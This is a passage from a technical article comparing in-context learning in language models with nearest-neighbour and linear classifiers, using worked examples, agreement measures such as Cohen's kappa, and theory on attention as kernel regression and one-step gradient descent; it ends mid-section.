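# Does In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Work More Like Nearest-Neighbour Lookup or Linear Classification?

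## The question, the two classifiers, and how likeness is measured

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to carry out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). For example, someone who wants to sort complaints into two groups can give the model a few labelled complaints followed by an unlabelled one, and the model will usually supply the missing label. OpenAI's paper on its model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), made this practice famous as few-shot prompting. The GPT-3 team typically used 10 to 100 examples because no more would fit into the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model could take at once.

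An example here is a labelled input in the prompt, and the query is the unlabelled input that the language model has to classify. Statistics had standard methods for predicting a label from examples long before there were language models, so it is natural to ask which of them the model's behaviour resembles. One candidate finds the examples most similar to the query and copies their labels. Another uses all the examples to place one straight boundary between the classes. A third compares the query with the average of each class.

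A complete prompt can be very short. This one gives seven points in a plane, four with label A and three with label B, and ends on the query:

```
Input: 0, 0       Label: A
Input: 6, 4       Label: B
Input: 0, 2       Label: A
Input: 4, 6       Label: B
Input: 2, 0       Label: A
Input: 6, 6       Label: B
Input: 5.5, 5.5   Label: A
Input: 5.6, 5.5   Label:
```

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get a classification from these, an experimenter compares the probabilities of the permitted labels and takes the largest. The GPT-3 team did this for multiple-choice tasks, usually scoring each answer per token so that long answers were not penalized for their length. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, had four open-weight models label rows of tables, and took the highest-scoring valid label among the twenty most likely first tokens.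 Other experimenters let the model write its answer. Both methods produce one label per query, as an ordinary classifier does, so the model's labels can be compared with the classifier's query by query.

The comparison is not quite equal, because a classifier fitted to seven points has only those points, while a language model also has knowledge from pretraining. If the labels are "positive" and "negative" rather than A and B, the model may classify the query correctly with no examples at all. The GPT-3 paper deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

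### Three ways to use labelled examples

Write the examples as $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, where $x_i$ is a list of numbers and $y_i$ a label, and write $x$ for the query. The k-nearest-neighbours classifier (kNN) measures the distance $d(x,x_i)$ from the query to every example, keeps the set $N_k(x)$ of the $k$ closest, and returns their most common label:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_c \sum_{i\in N_k(x)} \mathbf{1}[y_i=c].$$

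The bracket counts 1 when example $i$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. With $k=1$ the rule copies the single closest example, and the usual name is 1-NN. Distance-weighted kNN gives near neighbours a larger vote, most simply by dividing each vote by the distance:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_c \sum_{i\in N_k(x)} \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]}{d(x,x_i)}.$$

kNN has no training step. The classifier consists of the stored examples and a distance measure, and its accuracy depends heavily on which measure is used. When Wang and colleagues measured distance on the columns of their tables, weighted kNN averaged 85.75% accuracy over 19 datasets. When they turned each row into text and measured distance between the text's embeddings (the vectors a language model uses to encode it), the same rule's average accuracy fell to 69.89%. A claim that a model behaves like kNN therefore needs to specify the space in which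 distance is measured. Attention, the operation by which a token in a transformer gathers information from other tokens according to how well they match, can act as a similar weighted vote.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It returns B when $w\cdot x > b$ and A otherwise. In two dimensions the boundary is a line, and in three it is a plane. *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, gives an example that uses the words in a newswire story as features to classify whether it is about interest rates. The words "rate" and "discount" have weights of 0.67 and 0.46, while "dlrs" and "world" have weights of −0.71 and −0.35 because they suggest a story about currency. A document with just these four words scores 0.07, just above the threshold of zero,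 so it is put in the interest-rate class.

Logistic regression is a standard way of finding the weights. It turns the score into a probability,

$$P(\mathrm{B}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x-b)}},$$

and picks the $w$ and $b$ that give the observed labels the highest joint probability. After that one can throw the examples away. There is a wrinkle that matters for prompts, which tend to hold few examples. If some line separates the two classes perfectly, then infinitely many do, and the plain method has no finite answer: doubling the weights always improves the fit a little. Practitioners add a penalty on large weights, and the size of the penalty affects the boundary. So "logistic regression" names a small family of classifiers rather than one.

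The prototype classifier averages the examples of each class and returns the class whose average lies closest to the query:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}x_i,\qquad \hat y(x)=\arg\min_c \|x-\mu_c\|.$$

This sounds like a cousin of kNN, since it too goes by distance. With two classes, however, it is a linear classifier. The query is closer to B's average exactly when $\|x-\mu_A\|^2>\|x-\mu_B\|^2$. If one multiplies out both sides, the term $x\cdot x$ appears on each and cancels, and what remains is

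$$(\mu_B-\mu_A)\cdot x>\tfrac12\left(\|\mu_B\|^2-\|\mu_A\|^2\right).$$

That is the form $w\cdot x>b$, with the difference between the averages as the weights. And one can unpack the left-hand side again, because each average is a sum over examples:

$$(\mu_B-\mu_A)\cdot x=\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}x_i\cdot x-\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}x_i\cdot x.$$

Read this way, the rule keeps every example, and each one votes with a weight equal to its dot product with the query. Only the order of the arithmetic has changed, so the boundary is still a straight line. Conversely, logistic regression on the squares of the coordinates can draw a circular boundary without keeping any examples. Whether a system keeps every example is therefore a separate question from whether its boundary is curved. Showing that a model uses its examples one by one when it answers is not enough to show that it behaves like kNN.

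### Seven points and a query

The prompt above brings out the differences. Its query is (5.6, 5.5), and the distances to the examples are as follows.

| Example | Label | Distance to the query |
|---|---|---|
| (5.5, 5.5) | A | 0.10 |
| (6, 6) | B | 0.64 |
| (6, 4) | B | 1.55 |
| (4, 6) | B | 1.68 |
| (2, 0) | A | 6.57 |
| (0, 2) | A | 6.60 |
| (0, 0) | A | 7.85 |

1-NN returns A, since the closest example has that label. Plain 3-NN returns B by two votes to one. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its distance makes the answer A again, because the A example has a weight of 10, while the two B examples have weights of 1.56 and 0.64, or about 2.2 together.

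For the prototype rule, the average of class A is (1.875, 1.875) and the average of class B is (5.33, 5.33). The query is 5.20 from the A average and 0.31 from the B average, so the rule labels it B. Both averages are on the diagonal, so the boundary is the line $x_1+x_2=7.21$. The query's coordinates add up to 11.1, which puts it on the B side. Logistic regression without a penalty has a boundary further out, at about $x_1+x_2=8.78$, and gives the query a probability of about 0.78 of being B. Its fitted coefficients are finite only because the A example at (5.5, 5.5) lies inside the triangle of B examples, so no line can separate the classes. Both linear rules misclassify that A example.

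The seven points are not enough to determine which answer is right. B is the better answer if the A at (5.5, 5.5) is a typo, but A is better if that point marks a real pocket of class A inside B's region. The Cambridge textbook draws the same distinction between a noise document, which misleads a classifier during training, and an enclave, which a linear classifier must get wrong but kNN can get right if there are enough examples.

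The query is more useful for telling classifiers apart. A model that outputs A is not behaving like the prototype rule or logistic regression, at least on the raw coordinates. A model that outputs B could be behaving like a linear classifier or like 3-NN. The linear classifiers can also disagree with each other. At the point (4, 4), the prototype rule gives B and logistic regression gives A, because the coordinates add up to 8, which falls between the two boundaries.

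### From accuracy to agreement, and from agreement to kappa

Comparing accuracy on the same queries is the most obvious way to compare a language model with a classifier, but a poor one, because two systems can reach the same accuracy by quite different strategies and so err on different inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) make this point in *Beyond accuracy*, which compares image-recognition networks with people. Wang and colleagues' tables include a clear example. On Credit G, a two-class dataset of 1,000 rows, the language model Gemma3-12B and distance-weighted kNN both scored 73.60%, yet they gave different labels to 9.60% of the queries. Only the model was right on 4.80% of the queries, and only kNN was right on another 4.80%.

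A better measure is agreement, the share of queries on which two classifiers give the same label, right or wrong. It compares individual queries, but accurate classifiers must agree often even if they work differently. If two classifiers are each 95% accurate on a two-label task, they disagree only where exactly one of them errs, which is at most 10% of the queries, so they must agree on at least 90%. If their errors are independent, they agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$ of the queries. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives this figure in arguing that raw overlap mostly restates accuracy. With more than two labels, two wrong answers may differ, so agreement is certain only on the queries that both classifiers get right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that independent models agree on at least 81% of cases when each is 90% accurate, and on at least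 25% when each is 50% accurate. Depending on the task, 90% agreement may therefore be good evidence that two classifiers are alike, or no evidence.

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$, subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce, and divides by the most that chance leaves available:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose two classifiers label 100 queries like this:

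| | Second gives A | Second gives B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gives A | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First gives B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 queries, so $p_o=0.90$. Each answers A 90% of the time, and two classifiers answering at random at that rate would agree with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. Kappa is then $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or about 0.44. If each answered A only half the time, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reworks a real and more extreme case. Two examiners gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but 52 of those shared ratings were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. It rose to 0.77 when the shared ratings were split evenly between yes and no. Kappa can also be low when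 two classifiers have similar accuracy. In one text task in *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026), kNN and a language model had accuracies of 0.59 and 0.58 but a kappa of just 0.09.

Kappa computed on labels corrects for how often each label occurs, but not for both classifiers being good at the task. If the two classes are equally common, the earlier pair of classifiers with 95% accuracy and independent errors agree on 90.5% of queries. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.81, even though the classifiers have nothing in common except being mostly right. Geirhos and colleagues avoid this by applying the same formula to correctness instead of labels. Their measure, error consistency, sets chance agreement at $p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. Error consistency is exactly zero for the independent pair and about 0.75 for Gemma3-12B and kNN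 on Credit G. That substantial likeness is perhaps unsurprising, since both had the same eight neighbours to work from.

Error consistency also has limits. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it cannot be high when the two accuracies differ a lot, and that it is undefined when both classifiers are perfect. At accuracies of 95% and 70%, its maximum is about 0.22, even if the better classifier's errors are all among the worse one's. A low value may therefore reflect only the difference in accuracy. Queries on which the candidate classifiers disagree, as 1-NN and logistic regression do at (5.6, 5.5), are more informative. When all the candidates give the same label, a model's agreement with them does not show which one it resembles most.

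### Outputs, internal computation, and what an architecture could do

Even with perfect measurements, a model's labels could match those of 1-NN on every query tried while the two used different algorithms. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same sorted list but get there by different steps. Similar output is necessary for a shared algorithm but not sufficient. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, acknowledge this limit in their own comparison of a Claude model with 252 configured classifiers. They had no access to weights or activations, and they call their account "behavioural, not mechanistic".

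A claim about a model's internal computation needs evidence from inside the model. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) examined GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, with its weights frozen. It found attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) that closely implemented nearest-neighbour lookup. Given an input, these heads attended to the label of the most similar earlier input. This shows that the operation is present in the network. Showing that the final label depends on those heads would require a further test, such as disabling them and checking whether the answers change.

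Another claim is that a transformer could carry out a given method if its weights were set suitably. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proves, for example, that with suitable weights a single layer of linear attention (attention without the step that makes the attention weights positive and sum to one) performs one step of gradient descent, a common way to fit linear models by reducing error step by step. The paper also reports that small transformers trained on such tasks arrive at weights matching the construction, though these are not language models that learned from ordinary text.

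Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, emphasise this distinction. One hypothesis is that, for a given task, there are weights that make a transformer carry out gradient descent in context. A far stronger hypothesis is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do this on any well-defined task, and proofs of the weaker hypothesis do little to support it. The paper also proposes a simple behavioural test. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, so a model that carried it out would also be unaffected by order. When LLaMA-7B was given the same eight news examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed with the order.

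The test also applies to methods other than the one it was aimed at. kNN (ties aside), the prototype rule and fully fitted logistic regression all give the same predictions whatever the order of the examples. If a language model's predictions change with the order, it is strictly none of the three, and the open question is how closely it resembles each of them, and where.

### Why the answer matters

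One practical reason the distinction matters is that a mislabelled example affects the two rules differently. Suppose the example at (5.5, 5.5) was mislabelled A and someone corrects it to B. Under 1-NN, the answer changes only for queries whose nearest example is this one, such as (5.6, 5.5). Under the prototype rule, the whole boundary shifts from $x_1+x_2=7.21$ to $6.04$, so even a query well away from the corrected point, such as (3.3, 3.3), changes from A to B. 1-NN labels that query B before and after the correction. Someone checking a prompt for errors would want to know whether a bad example causes wrong answers only near itself or slightly shifts the whole boundary.

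The answer also affects how to choose examples. If only the nearest examples count, each query should get the examples most similar to it. *In-Context Learning* (2024), a perspective paper from the field of information retrieval, argues for this because few-shot prompting is conceptually close to kNN, which makes picking examples a search problem. If the model instead fits one boundary to all the examples, a fixed set that covers both classes well might work for every query. Wang and colleagues tested replacing the eight nearest examples with eight chosen from the nearest 32 to balance the labels. Accuracy fell by 7.49 percentage points for Gemma3-12B and 10.58 for Qwen3-8B. This is consistent with the models relying on their closest examples, but it is not decisive, because the balancing also removed information about how common each label was in the neighbourhood.

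Using a language model can also be expensive. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table of 100,000 rows and 20 numeric columns would take about 16 million tokens as a prompt, which is more than frontier Claude models can accept and would cost about 80 dollars per attempt at the prices they used. kNN needs no prompt. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, with all the training rows available for retrieval, distance-weighted kNN averaged 85.50% over the 19 datasets. Gemma3-27B, the best of the four language models, averaged 85.26% from the same neighbours, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the other three did significantly worse. Narnoli and Surdeanu reach a similar conclusion for text, provided that the examples are relevant to the query. When they aren't, the language model's prior knowledge can keep it ahead. To replace a language model, a simple classifier only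 has to be accurate enough. Its likeness to the model matters when we want to use it to predict which queries the model will get wrong.

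## How attention can act as a vote among similar examples

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for every token in the prompt and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the only step in which one token's vector can affect another's, so anything the model learns from labelled examples has to reach the query through attention. A single attention head can implement a simple classifier that weights each example's label by how similar the example is to the query and adds up the weighted votes.

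### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies token vectors by learned matrices to produce three kinds of vector, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, explain. The token that is gathering information gets a query vector $q$. Each token $i$ that it can draw on gets a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. (The query itself is still the unlabelled input. The query vector is what the head computes from it.) The dot product $q\cdot k_i$ is the score of token $i$. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors:

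$$\text{output}=\sum_i \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}\,v_i.$$

Now suppose that each key encodes an example's input and each value encodes its label, with $y_i=1$ for B and $y_i=0$ for A. If we write $K(x,x_i)$ for $e^{q\cdot k_i}$, the output becomes

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_i w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{K(x,x_i)}{\sum_j K(x,x_j)}.$$

This is kernel regression, in which the kernel $K$ measures similarity. The result is B's share of the vote, and the classifier returns B when that share exceeds one half. Statisticians have used this formula, called the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, since 1964, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as an early precursor of attention. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the formula with that of attention and proposes that pretrained language models classify this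 way, with some evidence from inside one model.

In a real prompt, each input and its label are separate tokens. Because the label comes after the input, an earlier layer can copy information about the input into the label's vector. A head in a later layer can then match on that information and read off the label. Most of the theory skips this copying step by putting each input and its label into one token.

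### From dot products to distances

kNN ranks examples by distance, whereas attention ranks them by dot product, and the two rankings can differ. In the seven-point prompt, the query (5.6, 5.5) has a dot product of 61.05 with its nearest neighbour, the A example at (5.5, 5.5). Its dot product with the B example at (6, 6) is 66.6. A head that worked on the raw coordinates would therefore give the B example more weight, merely because that point is further from the origin. The squared distance shows where the discrepancy comes from:

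$$\|x-x_i\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|x_i\|^2-2\,x\cdot x_i.$$

If every vector has length 1, the right-hand side is $2-2\,x\cdot x_i$. The largest dot product then always belongs to the closest example, the second largest to the second closest, and so on. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, use this identity to show that softmax attention is kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel, in which an example's weight falls off with distance along a bell curve:

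$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)=e^{-1/\sigma^2}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{x\cdot x_i}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The factor $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ is the same for every example, so it cancels when we divide by the total, leaving softmax attention with scores $x\cdot x_i/\sigma^2$. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly an example's influence falls with distance from the query.

Equal lengths are a reasonable assumption, since most transformers rescale their vectors between layers. Some also rescale the query and key vectors, and *Test-time regression* (2025) offers a mathematical justification for doing so. A transformer could also rank examples by distance without equal lengths if each key had an extra entry $-\tfrac12\|x_i\|^2$ and the query vector had an extra entry of 1. The score would then be $x\cdot x_i-\tfrac12\|x_i\|^2$. In the seven-point prompt, this gives 30.8 for the A example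 and 30.6 for the B example at (6, 6), so the nearer example, A, correctly scores higher.

Attention also differs from textbook kernel regression in how it measures similarity. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that the classical method uses plain distance between inputs, while attention learns its measure from the labels seen in training. The learned matrices can stretch some directions and flatten others, so a head that looks up nearest neighbours may still predict differently from kNN on the raw columns of a table.

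### How local the vote is

Changing only the bandwidth $\sigma$ can change the answer. The table gives the Gaussian weights $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$ for the seven-point prompt, where $d$ is an example's distance from the query.

| Bandwidth σ | Weight of the A at (5.5, 5.5) | Weight of the three Bs | Weight of the three distant As | A's share of the vote | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.946 | 0.103 | 0.000 | 90% | A |
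| 1 | 0.995 | 1.360 | 0.000 | 42% | B |
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.972 | 2.345 | 53% | A |

At σ = 0.3, the closest example outweighs everything else, so the rule answers A, the same as 1-NN. At σ = 1, the three B examples together outweigh the closest example, so the answer is B, as it was under plain 3-NN, the prototype rule and logistic regression. The answer switches from A to B at a bandwidth of about 0.8.

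The answer returns to A when σ reaches about 7.6, but for a different reason. At σ = 10, even the most distant example has a weight of 0.73, so the vote is close to a count of the labels, which are four As and three Bs. The same rule would label a query A even if it were exactly on the B example at (6, 6). If we delete the A example at (0, 0), leaving three of each, the answer at σ = 10 becomes B.

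With the classes balanced, a very wide vote turns into a linear classifier. For large σ the weight is approximately $1-d^2/2\sigma^2$. When the classes' total weights are compared, the ones cancel because the classes are the same size, and the $\|x\|^2$ terms cancel as they did in the prototype rule. For the six remaining points, the boundary approaches the straight line $x_1+x_2=6.32$ as σ grows, parallel to the prototype rule's boundary at $x_1+x_2=7.83$. One attention head can therefore resemble 1-NN or a linear classifier, depending on σ.

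In a transformer, the bandwidth depends on the scale of the scores. These are usually divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is now the number of entries in a key vector. Santos and colleagues show that this gives a bandwidth of $d^{1/4}$ for unit-length vectors. With 64 entries, the bandwidth is about 2.8, which is larger than the greatest possible distance between two unit vectors, 2. The most similar example possible would therefore get only 1.28 times the weight of the least similar one. To concentrate the vote on the most similar examples, the learned matrices have to make the query and key vectors longer. Veličković and colleagues prove that sharp attention requires large weights in these matrices.

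They also prove that a vote becomes less sharp as the prompt grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no token out of $n$ can receive more than $e^{\delta}/(e^{\delta}+n-1)$ of the attention. In Google's Gemma 2B, given about 4,000 tokens of code, the average $\delta$ across heads was 5.69. A head with that spread could give one token at most 97% of its attention among 10 tokens, 23% among 1,000 and 7% among 4,000. Some heads had a much larger spread, up to 14.78, which is enough to put nearly all the attention on one token even at that length. So a head can act like 1-NN in a long prompt only if its scores are unusually spread out.

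### What training does to the bandwidth

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, analysed a single softmax head trained on many small regression problems, each with its own examples and query, to find which bandwidth training would favour. The best window (the region around the query whose examples have appreciable weight) is narrower when the target function changes quickly, because distant examples are misleading, and when there are more examples, since some are likely to be very close. The window is wider when labels are noisy, because averaging over more examples cancels out some of the noise. The best head weights all examples equally if the function is constant, and attends only to the nearest example if each small region has its own label.

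The experiments suggest that the head learned little about the functions except how fast they change. Heads trained on straight-line functions did well on cosine functions that change at the same rate, while heads trained on cosines that change ten times faster or slower did badly, even though they were trained on functions of the right shape. In another set of problems, only some directions in the input affected the label, and the trained head learned a measure of similarity that left out the others. Linear attention can't adjust its window in this way, because multiplying all its scores by a constant leaves the relative weights unchanged.

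The same thing happens in classification. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, trained one softmax attention layer on prompts with 100 examples in five classes. For each prompt, they drew five hidden class vectors on a sphere and gave every point the label of the closest one. Although this rule is prototype-like, the layer usually learned to attend to similar examples and copy their labels, and it adjusted its bandwidth to the task. When the researchers fixed the bandwidth at 1, the layer lost much of its advantage over linear attention. In a minority of training runs, the layer instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. The researchers also describe the usual behaviour as one step of kernel gradient descent, which makes it a kind of model fitting as well.

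### Training a layer to become 1-NN

A head approximates 1-NN when its bandwidth is small enough, and Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that training can find such a head. They studied a single softmax attention layer, with prompts whose inputs are uniformly random points on a unit sphere. In the simplest case, each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The layer's target is the label of the example nearest to the query. Because the labels are unrelated to the positions, the +1 and −1 regions form an irregular patchwork, and no straight boundary would help separate them.

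The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating the sphere changes none of the distances, so on average the training updates have no preferred direction. This reduces a matrix of weights to two numbers. One multiplies the dot products and so acts as $1/\sigma^2$. The other stops the query from attending to itself, since it has no label to copy. Li and colleagues show that gradient descent makes both grow without limit, with the second staying larger than the first. The bandwidth therefore shrinks towards zero, and so does the difference between the layer's output and the 1-NN label.

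The guarantee assumes that training starts with all the adjustable weights at zero except one, which already suppresses the query's attention to itself, and that the value matrix stays fixed throughout. Simulations with random starting weights also converged to 1-NN, for 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions, though more slowly with more examples or dimensions. After training, the layer also matches 1-NN on quite different data, provided the new inputs still lie on the sphere and the query is not almost equally close to two examples with different labels.

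Li and colleagues trained the layer on labels produced by 1-NN, so its resemblance to 1-NN shows that a layer can learn this rule when it is the right answer, not that layers generally tend to copy the closest example. When Collins and colleagues used targets from smoother functions, the best window was wider.

### Why three neighbours are harder than one

Slightly widening the window cannot turn 1-NN into 3-NN for every prompt, although it appeared to do so at σ = 1. Wu and Cao (2026) proved this in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*. Let $K$ be the number of neighbours that vote and $N$ the number of examples. For any odd $K$ from 3 to $N-2$, and any fixed weights, there is a prompt for which one attention layer gives the wrong label in a single pass, even if the distances from the query to the examples are all clearly different.

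The case of $K=3$ shows why. In the prompts used for the proof, an example's influence depends on its own distance from the query and its position in the prompt, but not on where the other examples are. (The softmax denominator does depend on them, but it is always positive, so it cannot change which label wins.) Suppose the three nearest examples, P, R and S, are 4, 5 and 6 small steps from the query. If P has one label and R and S have the other, R and S must win, so their combined influence must exceed P's.

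If two other examples now move in to distances of 2 and 3 steps while P, R and S stay where they are, P becomes the third nearest, and R and S should no longer count. When those two have opposite labels, P has the deciding vote. P's label must win even if R and S both have the other label, so P's influence must exceed theirs combined. This requirement and the earlier one cannot both hold. 1-NN avoids the contradiction because it only needs each example to outweigh everything further away, which a narrow enough bandwidth achieves when the distances are clearly separated.

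Standard softmax attention differs from kNN because it gives every example some weight, depending on its score, while kNN depends only on how the examples rank. As Santos and colleagues note, an attention rule that kept only the $k$ highest scores and gave them equal weight would be exactly kNN.

### Retrieving neighbours one at a time

The same layer can do the job if it is allowed to produce intermediate tokens before it answers, a process Wu and Cao call "chain of thought". These tokens are vectors rather than words. Each contains a copy of the query's input, a running total of the labels retrieved so far, and a record of which examples those labels came from. The record is possible because each example's position marker is at right angles to all the others, so a sum of markers still shows which ones were added.

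At each step, the layer scores every example by its dot product with the query and subtracts 2 if the example is already in the record. Dot products between unit vectors range from −1 to 1, so a used example scores below every unused one, even if it matches the query perfectly (the proof excludes points exactly opposite the query). The layer then multiplies all the scores by a large number so that the attention retrieves only the best remaining example. It adds that example's label to the total and its marker to the record. After $K$ steps, the sign of the total is the majority label.

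For the query in the seven-point prompt, with −1 for A and +1 for B, the procedure would go through these steps (using distances, since the points do not have unit length):

| Step | Example retrieved | Label | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5.5, 5.5) | A | −1 |
| 2 | (6, 6) | B | 0 |
| 3 | (6, 4) | B | +1 |

The final total is positive, so the answer is B, as 3-NN requires.

Wu and Cao also proved that gradient descent can find this arrangement starting from weights of zero. Training on the first step alone is enough, because the layer learns to retrieve the nearest example and mark it as used, and repeating that operation produces the remaining steps. The proof again relies on strict assumptions. Inputs are uniformly random on the unit sphere, labels are uncorrelated with one another, and the value matrix is fixed. Training uses the exact average error over all possible prompts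 instead of a finite sample, and the position markers are shuffled at random for every prompt.

The experiments are perhaps more informative than the proof about how a layer behaves when it produces its output in a single pass. Wu and Cao trained separate single-pass models on the correct 1-NN, 3-NN and 5-NN answers, using prompts of 40 examples in 10 dimensions. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of the step-by-step model and a perfect 1-NN classifier.

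| | 1-NN task | 3-NN task | 5-NN task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, with intermediate tokens | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| One layer, single pass | 100.0% | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| Perfect 1-NN classifier | 100% | 75% | 68.75% |

The last row follows from the random labels. The nearest example disagrees with the majority of three only if both other neighbours have the opposite label, which happens a quarter of the time. The single-pass scores almost match that row. When Wu and Cao tested the model trained on 3-NN answers against 1-NN answers, it scored 100%, so it had learned to copy the closest example even though it was trained on majority votes. Using four heads or two layers made almost no difference, with accuracies of about 75% on the 3-NN task and 69% on the 5-NN task.

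A language model that has to give a label immediately also has no intermediate tokens to work with, but it has many layers, and the impossibility proof covers only one. The two-layer model's failure reflects the solution that training found in that experiment, and a larger model might learn a better one. A model could also agree with 3-NN most of the time without contradicting the proof. The proof shows that every single-pass layer fails to match 3-NN on some prompt, but such prompts may be rare in ordinary use.

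### Small transformers, and more than one layer

All these results show what small transformers can be trained to do, but not what language models learn from ordinary text. The theorems make it plausible that some heads in a language model work this way, but they don't show how many do or how much those heads affect the final label.

With several layers, the vote may change. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, trained attention-only softmax transformers on problems with linear boundaries between several classes. To make the learned weights readable, they trained a second version that randomly shuffled the input features and class labels within every layer. Its predictions closely matched those of the original. In the readable version, the examples attend to one another, and the query attends to the examples. Two examples attend to each other more strongly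 if their inputs are similar and their labels agree, and each layer uses the same attention weights to update both the inputs and the labels. Lutz and colleagues prove that these updates move the classes further apart when label agreement dominates. The query accumulates evidence for each class as the examples move.

In such a model, the example that starts out closest to the query may no longer be the closest by the last layer. The model's predictions could then agree poorly with kNN on the original coordinates, even though every layer weights examples by similarity.

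## How a transformer can fit a linear classifier while reading the prompt

Fitting a linear classifier means searching for good weights. A single layer of attention can take the first step of that search by adding up the labels of the examples in the prompt, each weighted by how similar its example is to the query.

### One gradient step in one layer

Gradient descent starts from some set of weights, works out how the error on the examples would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Write $y_i=1$ for label B and $y_i=-1$ for label A. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between score and label:

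$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2.$$

A step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

If the weights start at zero, every score $w\cdot x_i$ is zero and only the label remains in the bracket. The new weights are then $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the query's score is

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

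A positive score means B. Without softmax, an attention head outputs $\sum_i (q\cdot k_i)\,v_i$, which equals this score if the query vector is $x$, the keys are the examples' inputs and the values are their labels times $\eta/n$. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al.) gives matrices that do this. Each token holds an input and its label side by side. The key and query matrices keep the input and blank out the label, and the value matrix picks out the label. The layer outputs only the classifier's prediction and never stores the classifier's weights as a vector.

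Training can also find these matrices. The researchers trained a layer on a stream of regression problems, each with ten examples, ten input columns and new true weights. Its predictions matched those of a gradient step, even on inputs larger than any in training. When inputs and labels arrived as separate tokens, as in a real prompt, a two-layer model performed like one gradient step rather than two, apparently because its first layer copied each label next to its input.

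A single softmax head did worse than a gradient step on these problems. For small scores $s$, $e^s$ is roughly $1+s$, so softmax adds an unwanted constant to every example's weight. Two heads came much closer to the gradient step, because one head can subtract the other's constant. The trained weights showed roughly this cancellation.

### The same sum as a vote and as a difference of averages

The formula for $\hat y(x)$ is a vote in which each example's label counts in proportion to its dot product with the query. It is also closely related to the prototype rule, which we can see by centring the data, meaning that we subtract the average input, $m$, from every example and from the query. Without centring, the boundary must pass through the origin. On the seven-point prompt, this boundary would assign B to every point whose coordinates have a positive sum, including the A examples at (2,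 0) and (0, 2).

After centring, the two classes' total deviations from $m$ are equal and opposite, and the sum simplifies to

$$\sum_i y_i(x_i-m)=\frac{2\,n_A n_B}{n}\,(\mu_B-\mu_A).$$

The weights after one step are therefore proportional to the difference between the class averages, as in the prototype rule. The thresholds are the same if the classes are the same size, but otherwise can differ slightly, because the gradient step's boundary passes through the overall average while the prototype rule's passes midway between the class averages. With four As and three Bs, the gradient step's boundary is $x_1+x_2=6.71$ and the prototype rule's is $x_1+x_2=7.21$.

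Here are the votes for the query (5.6, 5.5), leaving out the constant $\eta/n$.

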